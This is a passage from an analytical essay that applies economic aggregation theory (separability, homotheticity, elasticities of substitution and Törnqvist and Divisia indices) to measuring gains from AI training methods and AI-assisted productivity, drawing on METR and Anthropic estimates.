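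The group model may still predict average spending well. But its coefficients no longer equal the sums of the coefficients on the individual prices, so they can mislead an economist estimating how a tax on one good would affect demand.

Shumway and Davis measured how much grouping can distort estimates, using American farm data from 1950 to 1992. Combining livestock and crops into one output changed only three of 16 price elasticities by more than 10%. Combining hired labor, capital and other purchased inputs changed seven of nine elasticities by more than 10%, and one of them more than doubled. A 1% rise in input prices reduced livestock output by 4.63% in the detailed model but by only 1.44% in the combined model.

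Earlier tests had clearly supported combining the inputs, on grounds of separability, but had given only ambiguous support for combining the outputs. Passing a test was therefore a poor guide to the size of the error. Shumway and Davis add that choosing the wrong form of equation causes larger errors than combining does, which is only slightly reassuring for users of indices.

### A noisy skill and a lagging skill

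Suppose a researcher simulates many training methods, each with a gain in factual recall and a gain in mathematics, and uses the geometric mean of the two gains as the index. In the first simulation, a coin toss decides which skill's gain is twice the index and which is half. In the second, the gain in recall is always the square root of the index, so recall falls further behind as methods improve. The user values a model at the weighted geometric mean of its effective compute in the two skills, with a weight of 3/4 on recall and 1/4 on mathematics. G is the gain for this user.

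| Index | Coin toss: recall and mathematics | G | Lagging recall: recall and mathematics | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 8, or 8 and 2 | 2.8 or 5.7 | 2 and 8 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 8 and 32, or 32 and 8 | 11.3 or 22.6 | 4 and 64 | 8 |

With the coin toss, the average G is 1.06 times the index in both rows, so when the index rises fourfold, the user's gain also rises fourfold on average. The index can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 for any one method. A user choosing between two particular models should therefore look at recall separately, but a forecaster who wants the average over many methods can ignore recall.

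When recall lags, a fourfold rise in the index raises G only 2.8-fold. The forecaster could fit the curve G = index^0.75 to these results, and it would predict well as long as recall kept lagging in the same way. But the exponent combines the effect of better methods with the effect of a widening gap, just as b + ck did for prices. If someone then invented a method with a gain of 16 in both skills, the curve would predict a G of 8, but the true value would be 16.

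Lewbel's condition can also fail without any correlation, and a test for linear relationships would miss the failure. Suppose the coin toss multiplies or divides by 2 when the index is 4, but by 4 when the index is 16. Neither skill lags on average, but the larger deviations at an index of 16 raise the average G there from 17 to 20.

A test of the condition on real training methods would have less data than the farm economists had, and they struggled with 37 annual observations. Few methods have separately measured gains in many skills, and a test on five or ten methods would rarely reject the condition. Benchmark scores are more plentiful, and the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the score that an overall capability index predicts is a similar kind of deviation.

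If one skill does lag, a second index may solve the problem. A researcher could group recall with other tests of knowledge in one index, and mathematics with coding in the other. Each skill's deviation from its group's index would have to be independent of both indices. For example, the gain in history could fall short of the knowledge index at random, but the shortfall could not tend to be larger when the gain in mathematics was large.

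The groups would also have to be useful. Van Eenoo warns that a statistical search may produce groups that meet the condition but are irrelevant to the question, such as a mix of foods and other goods when the economist wants to study food. A forecaster interested in software would have the same problem with a group that combined coding, translation and recall.

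## Skills combined in a stable way: separability

Gains that follow no pattern can still reduce to one number if the user trades one skill off against another in the same way whatever else changes. Economists call this condition weak separability.

Leontief (1947, *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*) and the Japanese economist Masazo Sono found the separability condition independently (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975, *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*). The condition applies equally to a household's tastes and a factory's machines, and most of the evidence on it comes from studies of those two.

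### From trade-offs to an index

Let V(s₁, s₂, s₃, x) be what a model is worth to a user. Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are its levels in recall, coding and mathematics, and x is anything else that affects its worth, such as the size of the user's staff. Let Vᵢ be the extra worth per unit of a small improvement in skill i. Then V₃/V₂ is the amount of coding the user would give up for one more unit of mathematics. The skills are separable from x if a change in x never alters this rate or the rate for any other pair of skills:

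∂(Vᵢ/Vⱼ)/∂x = 0

The rate may still depend on the skills themselves. For example, a user may care less about further progress in mathematics once the model is good at it.

When the condition holds, we can write V(s₁, s₂, s₃, x) as W(S(s₁, s₂, s₃), x). The function S combines the three skills into one number, and W turns that number and x into the model's worth. The proof has four steps and assumes that V rises smoothly with every skill.

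1. Choose a reference value x₀ and let S be the worth of each skill profile at that value, so S(s₁, s₂, s₃) = V(s₁, s₂, s₃, x₀).
2. Take any two models with the same S. We can get from the first to the second by tiny exchanges, each giving up a little of one skill for just enough of another to keep V unchanged at x₀.
3. At any other x, the user exchanges skills at the same rates. The same exchanges therefore keep V unchanged there too, so the two models are worth the same at every x.
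4. Once we know x, then, S alone determines V, and W is the function that does so.

Conversely, if V = W(S, x), then Vᵢ is the derivative of W with respect to S multiplied by the derivative of S with respect to skill i. Only the first factor depends on x, and it is the same for every skill, so it cancels in Vᵢ/Vⱼ and the ratio does not depend on x.

Barten and Böhm (1982), in *Consumer Theory*, define separability without calculus, as the requirement that the user rank skill profiles in the same order at every x. If one continuous valuation is separable, so is every other continuous valuation that ranks models in the same way. Separability therefore depends on the user's ranking, not on the scale used to measure worth.

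S is not unique, because its logarithm or its cube would put models in the same order, but all three give the same gain G. G is how many times as much compute the old method needs to reach the new model's S. Since x does not appear in S, the user's gain is also the same at every x.

### A company and its engineers

Suppose a company uses a model for coding and mathematics. In the running example, the new method has a gain of 5 in coding and 10 in mathematics. If we measure each skill in effective compute, with the compute of the training run as the unit, the old model has a level of 1 in both skills, and the new model has levels of 5 and 10.

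In the separable case, all H of the company's engineers work with the model, and a better model makes each of them more productive. The model is worth H√(s₂s₃). One more unit of mathematics is worth s₂/s₃ units of coding, which is half a unit for the new model, and this rate doesn't depend on H. The index is therefore S = √(s₂s₃), and the gain G is √50, or about 7.1. Hiring or firing engineers changes the model's value but not the gain.

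Now suppose the engineers write code themselves, each adding one unit to the company's coding. The value of the combined work is √((s₂ + H)s₃). One more unit of mathematics is worth (s₂ + H)/s₃ units of coding, so the rate depends on H. To find G, we look for the compute at which an old model, with a level of G in both skills, gives the same value as the new one. With 20 engineers, (G + 20)G must equal 25 × 10, which gives G = 8.7.

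| Engineers | Coding worth as much as one more unit of mathematics | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 9.6 |

A company with many engineers already has plenty of coding, so it mostly wants the model for mathematics, and its gain approaches 10.

No index of the two skills can rank models correctly for every number of engineers. Suppose one model has 9 in coding and 4 in mathematics, and another has 4 and 8. A company without engineers gets 9 × 4 = 36 from the first and 4 × 8 = 32 from the second, so it prefers the first. A company with 20 engineers gets (9 + 20) × 4 = 116 from the first and (4 + 20) × 8 = 192 from the second, so it prefers the second. Any index ranks the two models the same way for both companies, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

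Grouping the engineers with the model's coding does satisfy the condition, because an engineer and a unit of the model's coding are interchangeable whatever the level of mathematics. The company can therefore add them into one quantity, total coding. This total is useful for planning software work, but it cannot serve as an index of the model's skills because it includes the staff.

The same difficulty arises in factories with labor and machines. Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, gives an example in which the condition holds. With ten workers, a firm makes 100 units of output using either three machines of kind A and one of kind B, or two of A and three of B. With twenty workers, both combinations yield 200 units, so the number of workers does not affect how one kind of machine replaces the other.

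Desks and sound equipment in a classroom are less likely to meet the condition. A school with few teachers may put many pupils in each room and need sound equipment, while a school with many teachers can teach small groups without it. Brown reports the economist Robert Solow's view that the condition will seldom hold even approximately. One exception is a group of inputs that affects output only through something the group produces. A factory that uses two kinds of generator only for electricity can add up their generating capacity, because nothing else about them affects its output.

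### What homotheticity adds

Separability makes an index possible, but the index may not have a price. Economists studied this problem for households that budget in two stages. These households first divide their income among groups such as food and housing, then spend each group's budget without considering the others. Blackorby and colleagues point out that this procedure involves several questions with different answers.

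A household can divide its food budget correctly using food prices alone if and only if food is separable from everything else it buys. The price of housing can then affect which foods it chooses only by changing how much it spends on food. Barten and Böhm apply the same reasoning to time. If a household's tastes are separable across years, an economist can study this year's purchases using only this year's prices and total spending.

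Setting the food budget is harder, because the household would like to use a single price for all food. Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, showed that this is possible if each group is separable and also homothetic, which means that trade-offs inside the group depend only on the proportions of the goods. Each group then has a price index and a quantity index whose product is the group's spending. Gorman also found that price indices can be enough to set the budgets when the groups' values add up and each has a particular form. But if a separable group isn't homothetic, no price index and quantity index multiply to give its spending.

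Suppose a company pays a finished model $1 per coding task and $4 per mathematics task, and values the work at the square root of the number of coding tasks times the number of mathematics tasks. It spends half its budget on each kind, so $40 buys 20 coding tasks and 5 mathematics tasks, and the quantity index is √(20 × 5) = 10. The price index is twice the square root of the product of the prices, or 2 × √(1 × 4) = 4. Multiplying the two indexes gives the $40 spent. If the price of a coding task falls to 25 cents, $40 buys 80 coding tasks and 5 mathematics tasks. The quantity index rises to 20 and the price index falls to 2, so their product is still $40. The price index depends only on the two prices, so it halves for a company of any size.

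If the company needs its first ten coding tasks to keep old software running, it values only the tasks beyond those ten. Its trade-offs are still separable from everything else it buys, but no longer homothetic. One unit of the quantity index cost $14 at the old prices and costs $4.50 at the new ones, a 3.1-fold reduction. A hundred units cost $410 and now cost $202.50, only a twofold reduction. Large and small buyers with identical tastes therefore see different price reductions for the same group.

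Such assumptions are common in official statistics. The IMF explains that homothetic preferences give price statisticians a very simple way to account for shoppers who switch between products.

Nobody buys skills separately from a single training run, but homotheticity has a similar effect there. Suppose S doubles when effective compute doubles in every skill. The new model's index is then C × S(g₁, g₂, g₃), and the old method reaches GC × S(1, 1, 1) with compute GC. Setting the two equal gives

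G = S(g₁, g₂, g₃) / S(1, 1, 1).

C cancels, so G depends only on the three gains and is the stable function that a forecaster needs. This also makes effective compute behave like a proper quantity index. The laboratory gets GC units of effective compute, each unit requires 1/G units of actual compute, and the product of the two is C, the actual compute used.

### An index for one user

Separability guarantees that an index exists for one valuation, but not that two users share that index or that an analyst may choose any weights.

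Two hypothetical training methods use the same compute. Method A has a compute multiplier of 16 in coding and 1, meaning no gain, in mathematics. Method B has a multiplier of 4 in both. A software company uses the index s₂^¾ × s₃^¼, which puts three quarters of the weight on coding, and a mathematics institute reverses the weights. Each multiplies its index by the size of its staff, so the skills are separable from staff numbers in both valuations. Both indices are also homothetic.

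| User | Gain from method A | Gain from method B |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | 8 | 4 |
| Mathematics institute | 2 | 4 |
| Analyst with equal weights | 4 | 4 |

The company prefers A and the institute prefers B, and neither is mistaken. They assign B the same overall gain because its gains are equal across skills. An analyst who weights the skills equally rates the two methods the same, although each user finds its preferred method twice as good as the other.

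Economists face the same disagreement when they measure capital. In a comment on Brown's paper, Edwin Burmeister considers two industries that own the same machines. Each industry may have a valid index of its capital, but the two indices will generally differ by more than their units. An index for the whole economy may therefore not exist even if every industry has one.

An index that uses someone else's weights can lead to measured changes that never happened. Brown shows this for statistics that measure one industry's capital by dividing its value by an economy-wide price index. Suppose the economy's capital is half lathes and half shearing machines by value, but one industry's is 90% lathes. If lathes become 10% more expensive, the economy's index rises by 5% and the value of the industry's machines by 9%. The industry then appears to have about 4% more capital, even though it bought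 nothing. A published index of AI progress with average weights would mislead a user whose own weights are far from average in much the same way.

A user's weights can be hard to find. Diewert notes that even when separability holds, economists generally don't know the formula for S. He describes Kenneth Arrow's proposal to assume a convenient formula and estimate its weights from what people buy at different prices. This works because anyone who spends a total budget well must also choose the best mix within each group.

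A laboratory's choice of training text could reveal how it weights different skills in a similar way. Suppose moving a little text from mathematics to code would raise coding by 3% and lower mathematics by 1%. If the laboratory thinks its current mixture is best, it must value a 1% improvement in mathematics about as much as a 3% improvement in coding. The estimate would reflect the laboratory's priorities, which might differ from its customers'.

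### Tests on households and farms

Since researchers seldom observe trade-offs directly, they test separability through its effects on purchases. If food is separable from transport, a rise in bus fares can affect food purchases only by changing the food budget. Suppose a household with a larger food budget buys two extra kilograms of vegetables for every extra kilogram of bread. A rise in bus fares, with compensation for the lost income, must then change its purchases of vegetables and bread in the same two-to-one ratio.

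Tests of separability have given mixed results. Broad groups of farm products and foods often failed them in the studies described earlier. But Wohlgenant's *Lecture Notes for ECG 742* describes a test by Moschini, Moro and Green that did not reject separability. The test used American spending from 1947 to 1978, divided into seven goods, including pork, beef and veal, and everything other than food.

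The choice of equations also affects such tests. Wohlgenant explains that the Almost Ideal Demand System and the translog can satisfy the separability restrictions at one set of prices and incomes, but can satisfy them everywhere only if tastes are homothetic. An economist who uses either model and requires separability everywhere is therefore testing separability and homothetic tastes together, and a rejection does not show which assumption is false. Moschini and colleagues used the Rotterdam model, which does not have this problem.

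Economists often assume separability anyway, because they could not estimate their equations without it. A complete set of demand equations for n goods has (n² + n − 2)/2 separate parameters, or 209 for 20 goods, and few data sets can determine that many. But Van Eenoo warns that separability and homotheticity together severely restrict a demand model and can change its estimates significantly.

*Generalized Separability and Integrability* (Fally, 2022) studies looser conditions, under which all other prices affect demand for a good only through one common number. This still restricts how demand responds to income or to prices, though adding a second common number makes the demand system more flexible.

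### Brown's case for composite commodities

Brown compared the conditions under which economists could treat a country's machines, buildings and vehicles as a single quantity of capital. Some conditions concern different kinds of capital within an industry, and others concern different firms or industries.

| What must hold | What it combines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of labor does not affect trade-offs between machines | Machines within an industry | Tests need physical quantities of every kind of machine |
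| All firms use labor and machines in the same proportions | Firms | Real firms are unlikely to do so |
| Firms' efficiency follows a stable statistical distribution | Firms | Economists must estimate the distribution too |
| Labor's share of costs is the same in every industry | Machines and industries | It assumes competitive markets |
| The costs of using different machines move in proportion | Machines and industries | The pattern may not last |

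In principle, Brown rates separability highly. An index based on it remains valid through almost any change in prices, whether the cause is a monopoly, a shortage or a government policy, because it depends on how the machines work together. Only technical change that alters the trade-offs between machines would invalidate it. A composite commodity is less robust. Prices may move together for many reasons, and the group is no longer justified if the reason disappears.

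Brown nevertheless concludes that composite commodities are the only practical basis for testing measures of capital. Testing separability requires the physical quantities of thousands of kinds of equipment, but statisticians mostly record only firms' spending. They could turn spending into quantities by dividing it by a price index, but a valid price index depends on assuming the grouping they want to test. Proportional price movements are easier to check, and small departures from proportionality matter less than small departures from separability. Brown therefore recommends first forming groups whose prices move together, then using those groups to look for separability.

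Much of this argument also applies to skills, because researchers have no record of how people would trade coding for mathematics in every kind of work. They could follow Brown's order and look first for skills with equal gains. In the earlier example of five skills in two groups, a user would then have to specify only how the language skills as a group trade off against the technical ones. The user still needs that valuation because the two groups have different gains.

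### Trade-offs chosen on purpose

The publisher of an index can answer doubts about separability by choosing the trade-offs between skills. In the decathlon, for example, scoring tables fix how many points a long jump or a 1,500-metre time earns, so the trade-offs between events do not depend on the weather or on who else is competing. The organisers have decided what to reward, so they do not need to discover whether long jumps and running times are separable in nature.

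A government that wants to track how useful models are for software could similarly fix the weights on coding, mathematics and recall. The resulting index is separable by definition, so evidence about other people's preferences cannot refute it, though critics may argue that the weights don't suit the purpose.

Blackorby and colleagues observe that most empirical studies of spending also assume separability. But those studies use it to describe real households, so the assumption can be false. An index of chosen trade-offs can be wrong in the same way when someone uses it to predict what a model will do for a particular company or laboratory.

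In the example of the company whose engineers write code, an index designed for a company without engineers gives a gain of 7.1. A company with 100 engineers that relied on this figure would underestimate its own gain of 9.6 by about a quarter. The publisher could state the staff size the index assumes and publish the separate gains next to it, so that a company with a different staff can calculate its own G.

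## Speeding up some tasks and not others: how far weights can move the answer

An engineer whom AI helps with code but not documents can spend the saved hours on either, but a laboratory can't move savings between skills within a training run. Weights can therefore change the measured gain much more for a working day than for a training run. Cunningham, an economist at METR, analyses the working day in the draft that gave the range of 8.7% to 400% for a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take up a tenth of a person's time.

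### What the timetable reveals

A worker divides a day among n tasks, spending a share tᵢ of the day on task i. The worker's productivity in task i is Aᵢ, so the worker completes Aᵢtᵢ units of that task, and total output is y(A₁t₁, …, Aₙtₙ). The function y has constant returns, so doubling the units of every task doubles total output. AI multiplies productivity in task i by mᵢ. The gain G is V′/V, where V is the most the worker can produce in a day without AI and V′ is the most with it.

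In METR's example, an engineer takes one hour to write a document and five hours to complete a pull request. AI cuts the pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents, so the multipliers are 5 for pull requests and 1 for documents. The engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on each task, both before and after AI, and values the work at the square root of documents times pull requests. Daily output goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each, so G is √5, or about 2.24.

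An observer who doesn't know how the engineer values the work can still put limits on G.

1. The multipliers alone give the widest range. If AI had multiplied every task by the smallest multiplier, constant returns would give a gain of exactly that size, and the real improvement is at least as good. The same reasoning with the largest multiplier gives an upper limit. Here G is between 1 and 5.
2. The earlier time shares raise the lower limit. With AI, the old day's work takes only Σtᵢ/mᵢ of a day, so the worker could do it 1/(Σtᵢ/mᵢ) times over. This is the harmonic mean of the multipliers, weighted by the old shares. For the engineer, it is 1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67.
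3. The later shares, tᵢ′, lower the upper limit. Without AI, the new day's work would take Σtᵢ′mᵢ days. One old day could therefore have produced at least V′/(Σtᵢ′mᵢ), and V was the most it could produce, so G is at most Σtᵢ′mᵢ. This is the arithmetic mean, weighted by the new shares, and for the engineer it is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.

Someone with both timetables therefore knows that G is between 1.67 and 3. If AI had also made documents five times faster, every limit would be 5, in line with the composite commodity theorem.

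Cunningham and Whitfill trace the two tighter limits to A. A. Konüs's work on the cost of living. They also show that the upper limit can be very loose. One of the two researchers began building personal apps with an AI coding agent once it could produce a working app from a single request. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were worth little to him. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task", and counting the hours it would once have taken can overstate the gain by any factor.

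Cunningham gives a similar example in which the price of gold falls by 99%. Spending before the fall suggests that almost nobody benefits, because almost nobody was buying gold. Suppose people then spend 1% of their income on gold objects. Those objects would have cost about a whole year's income at the old price, so spending after the fall suggests that people have become twice as rich.

The limits from timetables also assume that the worker plans the day well. In an earlier METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20%. Developers with that mistaken belief could spend too many hours on AI-assisted work, which would make their timetables poor evidence of what the work is worth.

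### Choosing an average means choosing an elasticity

Narrowing the range to one number requires a formula for y. Cunningham uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution, ε, between the tasks AI speeds up and the rest:

y = [α(A₁t₁)^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−α)(A₂t₂)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here α sets the importance of the first task, and AI speeds up only the second. The gain follows in three steps.

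1. The worker moves time between the tasks until an extra minute is worth the same in both. This makes t₂/t₁ equal to ((1−α)/α)^ε × (A₂/A₁)^(ε−1).
2. Putting these times into the formula gives V^(ε−1) = α^ε A₁^(ε−1) + (1−α)^ε A₂^(ε−1). The two terms on the right are in the same ratio as the two time shares.
3. If the second task took a share s of the day, its term is a share s of the total. Multiplying A₂ by m multiplies that term by m^(ε−1).

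The gain is therefore

G = ((1−s) + s·m^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)).

This is an average of m and 1, weighted by the old time shares, and the type of average depends on the elasticity. It is the harmonic mean when ε is 0, the geometric mean when ε is 1 (as a limit) and the arithmetic mean when ε is 2. As ε grows, it approaches the larger of m and 1. Anyone who picks a type of average for a worker's speed-ups is therefore assuming how easily the tasks replace one another.

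Cunningham calculates the rise in output both for time shares from before the worker had AI and for shares from afterwards.

| Elasticity | 1.1 times faster on 50% of earlier time | 5 times faster on 10% of earlier time | 5 times faster on 10% of later time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Infinite | 10.0% | 400.0% | Impossible |

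The last two columns move in opposite directions. If tasks replace one another easily and AI-assisted work takes 10% of the day now, it must have taken much less before, about 2% when the elasticity is 2. A large speed-up on 2% of the day doesn't add much. Surveys of current AI use measure later shares, and putting those into a formula meant for earlier shares would give a gain of 40% instead of 8.7%. With perfect substitutes, the worker would do only the faster task, so a later share of 10% can't occur.

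We can calculate the elasticity, ε, from the faster task's share of time before and after the speedup. By the first step above, the ratio of time on the faster task to time on everything else changes by a factor of m^(ε−1). Suppose AI makes a task five times faster and its share of the day rises from 10% to 36%. The ratio then rises from 0.11 to 0.56, a factor of 5, so ε is 2.

Researchers disagree about which elasticities are realistic. Cunningham guesses that AI-assisted tasks are mostly substitutes for other work, because AI mainly speeds him up on things he would otherwise have skipped, such as literature reviews and fact-checking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the tasks in AI research as complements, with an elasticity of 0.61.

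With an elasticity that low, slow tasks hold back the total. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. At an elasticity of 0.61, even unlimited output on half the tasks raises total research only about sixfold. A forecaster who merged the two quantities into one number would miss this limit, because that number could keep rising while the human half of the work stayed the same. The Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), a published lecture, similarly suggests that economists may need to model technology as a long list of task productivities instead of a single scale factor.

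### A quarter of tasks or a ninth?

Cunningham applies the formula to *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The draft takes two inputs from the study: people use Claude for about 25% of tasks, and those tasks take 80% less time, which makes them five times faster. If tasks are done in fixed proportions, the day's work takes 20% less time, so output rises by 25%.

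The second input, an average saving of about 80%, matches the study. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional working alone and how long it took the person using Claude. The first input, a quarter for the share of tasks, doesn't appear in the study. Other work by Anthropic found AI use in at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of jobs, but that 36% is a share of jobs, not of anyone's time.

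METR's later note puts the share at about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages. Anthropic's result fits this. Its study adds up the logarithms of the speed-ups, weighted by time and wages, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of one. It estimates that productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years, or about 0.18 in logarithms. Dividing 0.18 by the logarithm of 5, which is 1.61, gives 11%.

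| Elasticity | G with 25% of time | G with 11% of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| Infinite | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Correcting the share of time to 11% cuts the gain by more than half at every finite elasticity in the table. When the elasticity is one, the gain falls from 50% to 19%. The elasticity still matters more, because at the corrected share the gain ranges from 10% to 400% depending on the elasticity.

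The fivefold speed-up is uncertain too. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks whose real duration was known, and their rank correlation with the real times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But the study leaves out time people spend checking or correcting Claude's work after the conversation, and the randomised trials it cites mostly found smaller savings, such as 56%, 26% and 14%. If the true time saving were 40% instead of 80%, the gain would fall from 19% to 6%, assuming the affected tasks take up 11% of the time and the elasticity is one.

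METR also objects that the study divides work too broadly. Anthropic sorts conversations into the tasks on O*NET, a US government list of what each occupation does. "Translate this paragraph into French" falls under a task that covers rewriting all kinds of documents in other languages. Claude may make translating that paragraph five times faster without speeding up the rest of a translator's work as much. People may also shift toward the translations that AI does well while spending as much time on translation as before. In that case, even a huge speed-up on the conversations Anthropic sees could come with only a tiny gain in value. For this reason, METR thinks the estimate is probably too high.

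In a January 2026 report, Anthropic repeated the calculation with other elasticities. The extra growth was 1.8 percentage points a year at an elasticity of one, 0.7 to 0.9 at 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 at 1.5. Allowing for tasks that Claude fails reduced the 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2. The choice of tasks to include had an even larger effect. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million. Including every task with at least 15 would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year.

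These figures aren't directly comparable with Cunningham's, because Anthropic averages the speed-ups within each occupation with an exponent of (ε−1)/ε instead of ε−1. That exponent is correct for workers who divide their time among tasks as they did before. If tasks that took 10% of a worker's time become five times faster and the elasticity is 2, it gives a gain of 26%, while a worker who can reallocate time gains 40%. A worker who can't reallocate time is in the same position as a laboratory with a single training run. But Anthropic's report describes workers as specialising in the faster tasks when the elasticity is above one. If they do, its formula understates their gain.

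### Counting the output instead

The elasticity matters much less if researchers measure the increase in people's output on the faster task instead of the increase in their speed. In a July note, Kwa (2026) of METR starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI speeds up only coding.

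For each elasticity, only one coding speed-up produces eight times as much code. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers move time away from code, so the speed-up must be very large. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend most of the day on code, and a small speed-up is enough. The first three figures in each row are Kwa's, and the last figure applies the same formula to a known eightfold speed-up.

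| Elasticity | Speed-up implied by eight times the code | Share of time on code afterwards | Researcher's gain | Gain if the speed-up itself were eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

The answer is so steady partly by luck. Near an elasticity of one, two effects of changing the elasticity almost cancel when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, and eight is close to 7.4. Kwa argues that output is the better guide at other values too, though by a smaller margin.

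Measured output also rules out some elasticities. With an elasticity of zero, the amount of code could at most double, because even a researcher who spent no time on code could only double the other half of the work. Kwa thinks it is safe to assume that Anthropic's researchers spend more than 17% of their time on code, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5.

This method still needs weights. Kwa chose the 50% share as roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. With an elasticity of one, a share of 30% gives a gain of 1.87 and a share of 70% gives 4.29, a far wider range than anything in the table's fourth column.

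Lines of code may also be a poor measure of output, because AI may use more lines for the same function and researchers may write programs they barely need. Dividing the increase by 1.83, a rough estimate of the extra length from METR's trial, leaves 4.4 times as much code. In a version of Kwa's analysis where AI helps less with high-stakes code, this adjusted figure gives a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. These figures describe a researcher's output, but research also needs computers, so the whole laboratory speeds up by less.

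### Small gains need only current shares

When AI makes a task only slightly faster, the task's current share of total time is usually enough to estimate the overall gain. Hulten (1978) proved a similar result for a whole economy in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. At any moment, the economy's productivity growth is the sum of each industry's productivity growth, weighted by the industry's total sales divided by the value of all final goods.

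The weights can add up to more than one because some industries supply others. Suppose a mill sells $40 of flour to a bakery, which sells $100 of bread. The weights are 0.4 and 1, and a 1% improvement in both businesses raises bread output by 1.4%. If none of a worker's tasks feeds into another, each task's weight is its share of the worker's time.

The elasticity doesn't appear in Hulten's formula because the worker has already divided the day well. The last minute on each task is worth the same, so moving a few minutes after a small improvement gains almost nothing. For speed-ups that aren't too large, the gain is approximately

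ln G ≈ s·ln m + ½(ε−1)·s(1−s)·(ln m)².

The first term is Hulten's, and only the second depends on the elasticity. For a task that takes half the day and becomes 1.1 times faster, the first term is 0.048, and raising the elasticity by one adds only 0.001. For a task that takes a tenth of the day and becomes five times faster, the first term is 0.16 and each unit of elasticity adds about 0.12, so the elasticity can't safely be ignored. The second term also nearly vanishes when s is close to one, because AI then speeds up almost everything equally. Perfect substitutes are an exception even for small gains, because any advantage makes the worker switch entirely to the faster task.

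When gains are large, the weights change as the task speeds up. In the fivefold case with an elasticity of 2, the faster task's share of the day rises from 10% to 36%. Using the old share throughout gives a gain of 17.5%, and using the new share gives 78%. The true gain is 40%, which an analyst can calculate exactly by splitting the speed-up into tiny steps and weighting each by the share at that step.

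Analysts rarely have such detailed records, but averaging the first and last shares works quite well here and gives 44%. Economists call an index with these averaged weights a Törnqvist index. Hillinger recommends such indexes for national accounts. In a numerical example with preferences that are not homothetic, Hillinger finds them more accurate than Fisher's "ideal" index, a common alternative.

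### When the order of improvements matters

Economists also add up many small gains with up-to-date weights to measure a country's productivity over decades, producing what is called a Divisia index. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, explains that the index may depend on the path the economy took as well as on where it started and finished. To avoid this, the function behind the index must exist and be homothetic or, in some uses, have constant returns (Hulten 1973; Samuelson and Swamy 1974).

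With constant returns, each weighted step equals the change in ln V, so the steps add up to ln V′ − ln V, whichever improvement came first. Without a homothetic valuation, people also change how they divide their time because they can now get more of everything, and these changes alter the weights on later improvements.

Suppose an engineer has to write four documents a day before doing anything else of value. The day's work is worth the number of documents beyond four, multiplied by the number of pull requests. Each document and each pull request takes an hour. In an eight-hour day, the engineer spends four hours on the required documents and splits the other four equally between extra documents and pull requests, so pull requests take two hours, or 25% of the day.

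AI then doubles the speed of both tasks. If pull requests get faster first, their improvement has a weight of 25%. If documents get faster first, the required ones take only two hours, and the engineer spends three of the remaining six on pull requests, so the improvement in pull requests has a weight of 37.5%. The improvement in documents adds 0.472 to the total in either order, because its weight doesn't depend on the speed of pull requests.

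| Order | Documents add | Pull requests add | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests first | 0.472 | 0.173 | 1.91 |
| Documents first | 0.472 | 0.260 | 2.08 |
| Both together | 0.472 | 0.221 | 2.00 |

The engineer ends up with the same tools in every case. Work that took sixteen hours now takes eight, so the correct speedup is 2, and only the last route gives it. A textbook chapter, *Welfare, Indices, and Aggregates*, describes the same problem for shoppers, where the total benefit from lowering two prices depends on which is lowered first.

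If a published index of AI progress updated its weights every year, two companies could adopt the same improvements in opposite orders and finish with identical tools but different scores.

Cunningham and Whitfill describe a measure that avoids the problem by fixing a level of achievement and comparing the time needed to reach it with and without AI. The result doesn't depend on the order of improvements, but it does depend on the level chosen. If AI doubles the engineer's speed on documents alone, the engineer reaches the old level of value 1.66 times as fast as before and the new level 1.56 times as fast. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting such an index has to state which level it uses.

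## From LSTMs to Transformers: when better algorithms count as more compute

A training method's gain can depend on the size of the run, much as an engineer's speed-up can depend on the level of achievement an analyst chooses. Counting a better method as extra compute requires a fixed exchange rate, meaning that one operation under the new method always replaces the same number of operations under the old one. In 1965, the economist Franklin Fisher asked when such a rate exists for machines of different vintages. Without one, economists can't add a country's old and new machines into a single capital stock.

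### Adding old machines to new ones

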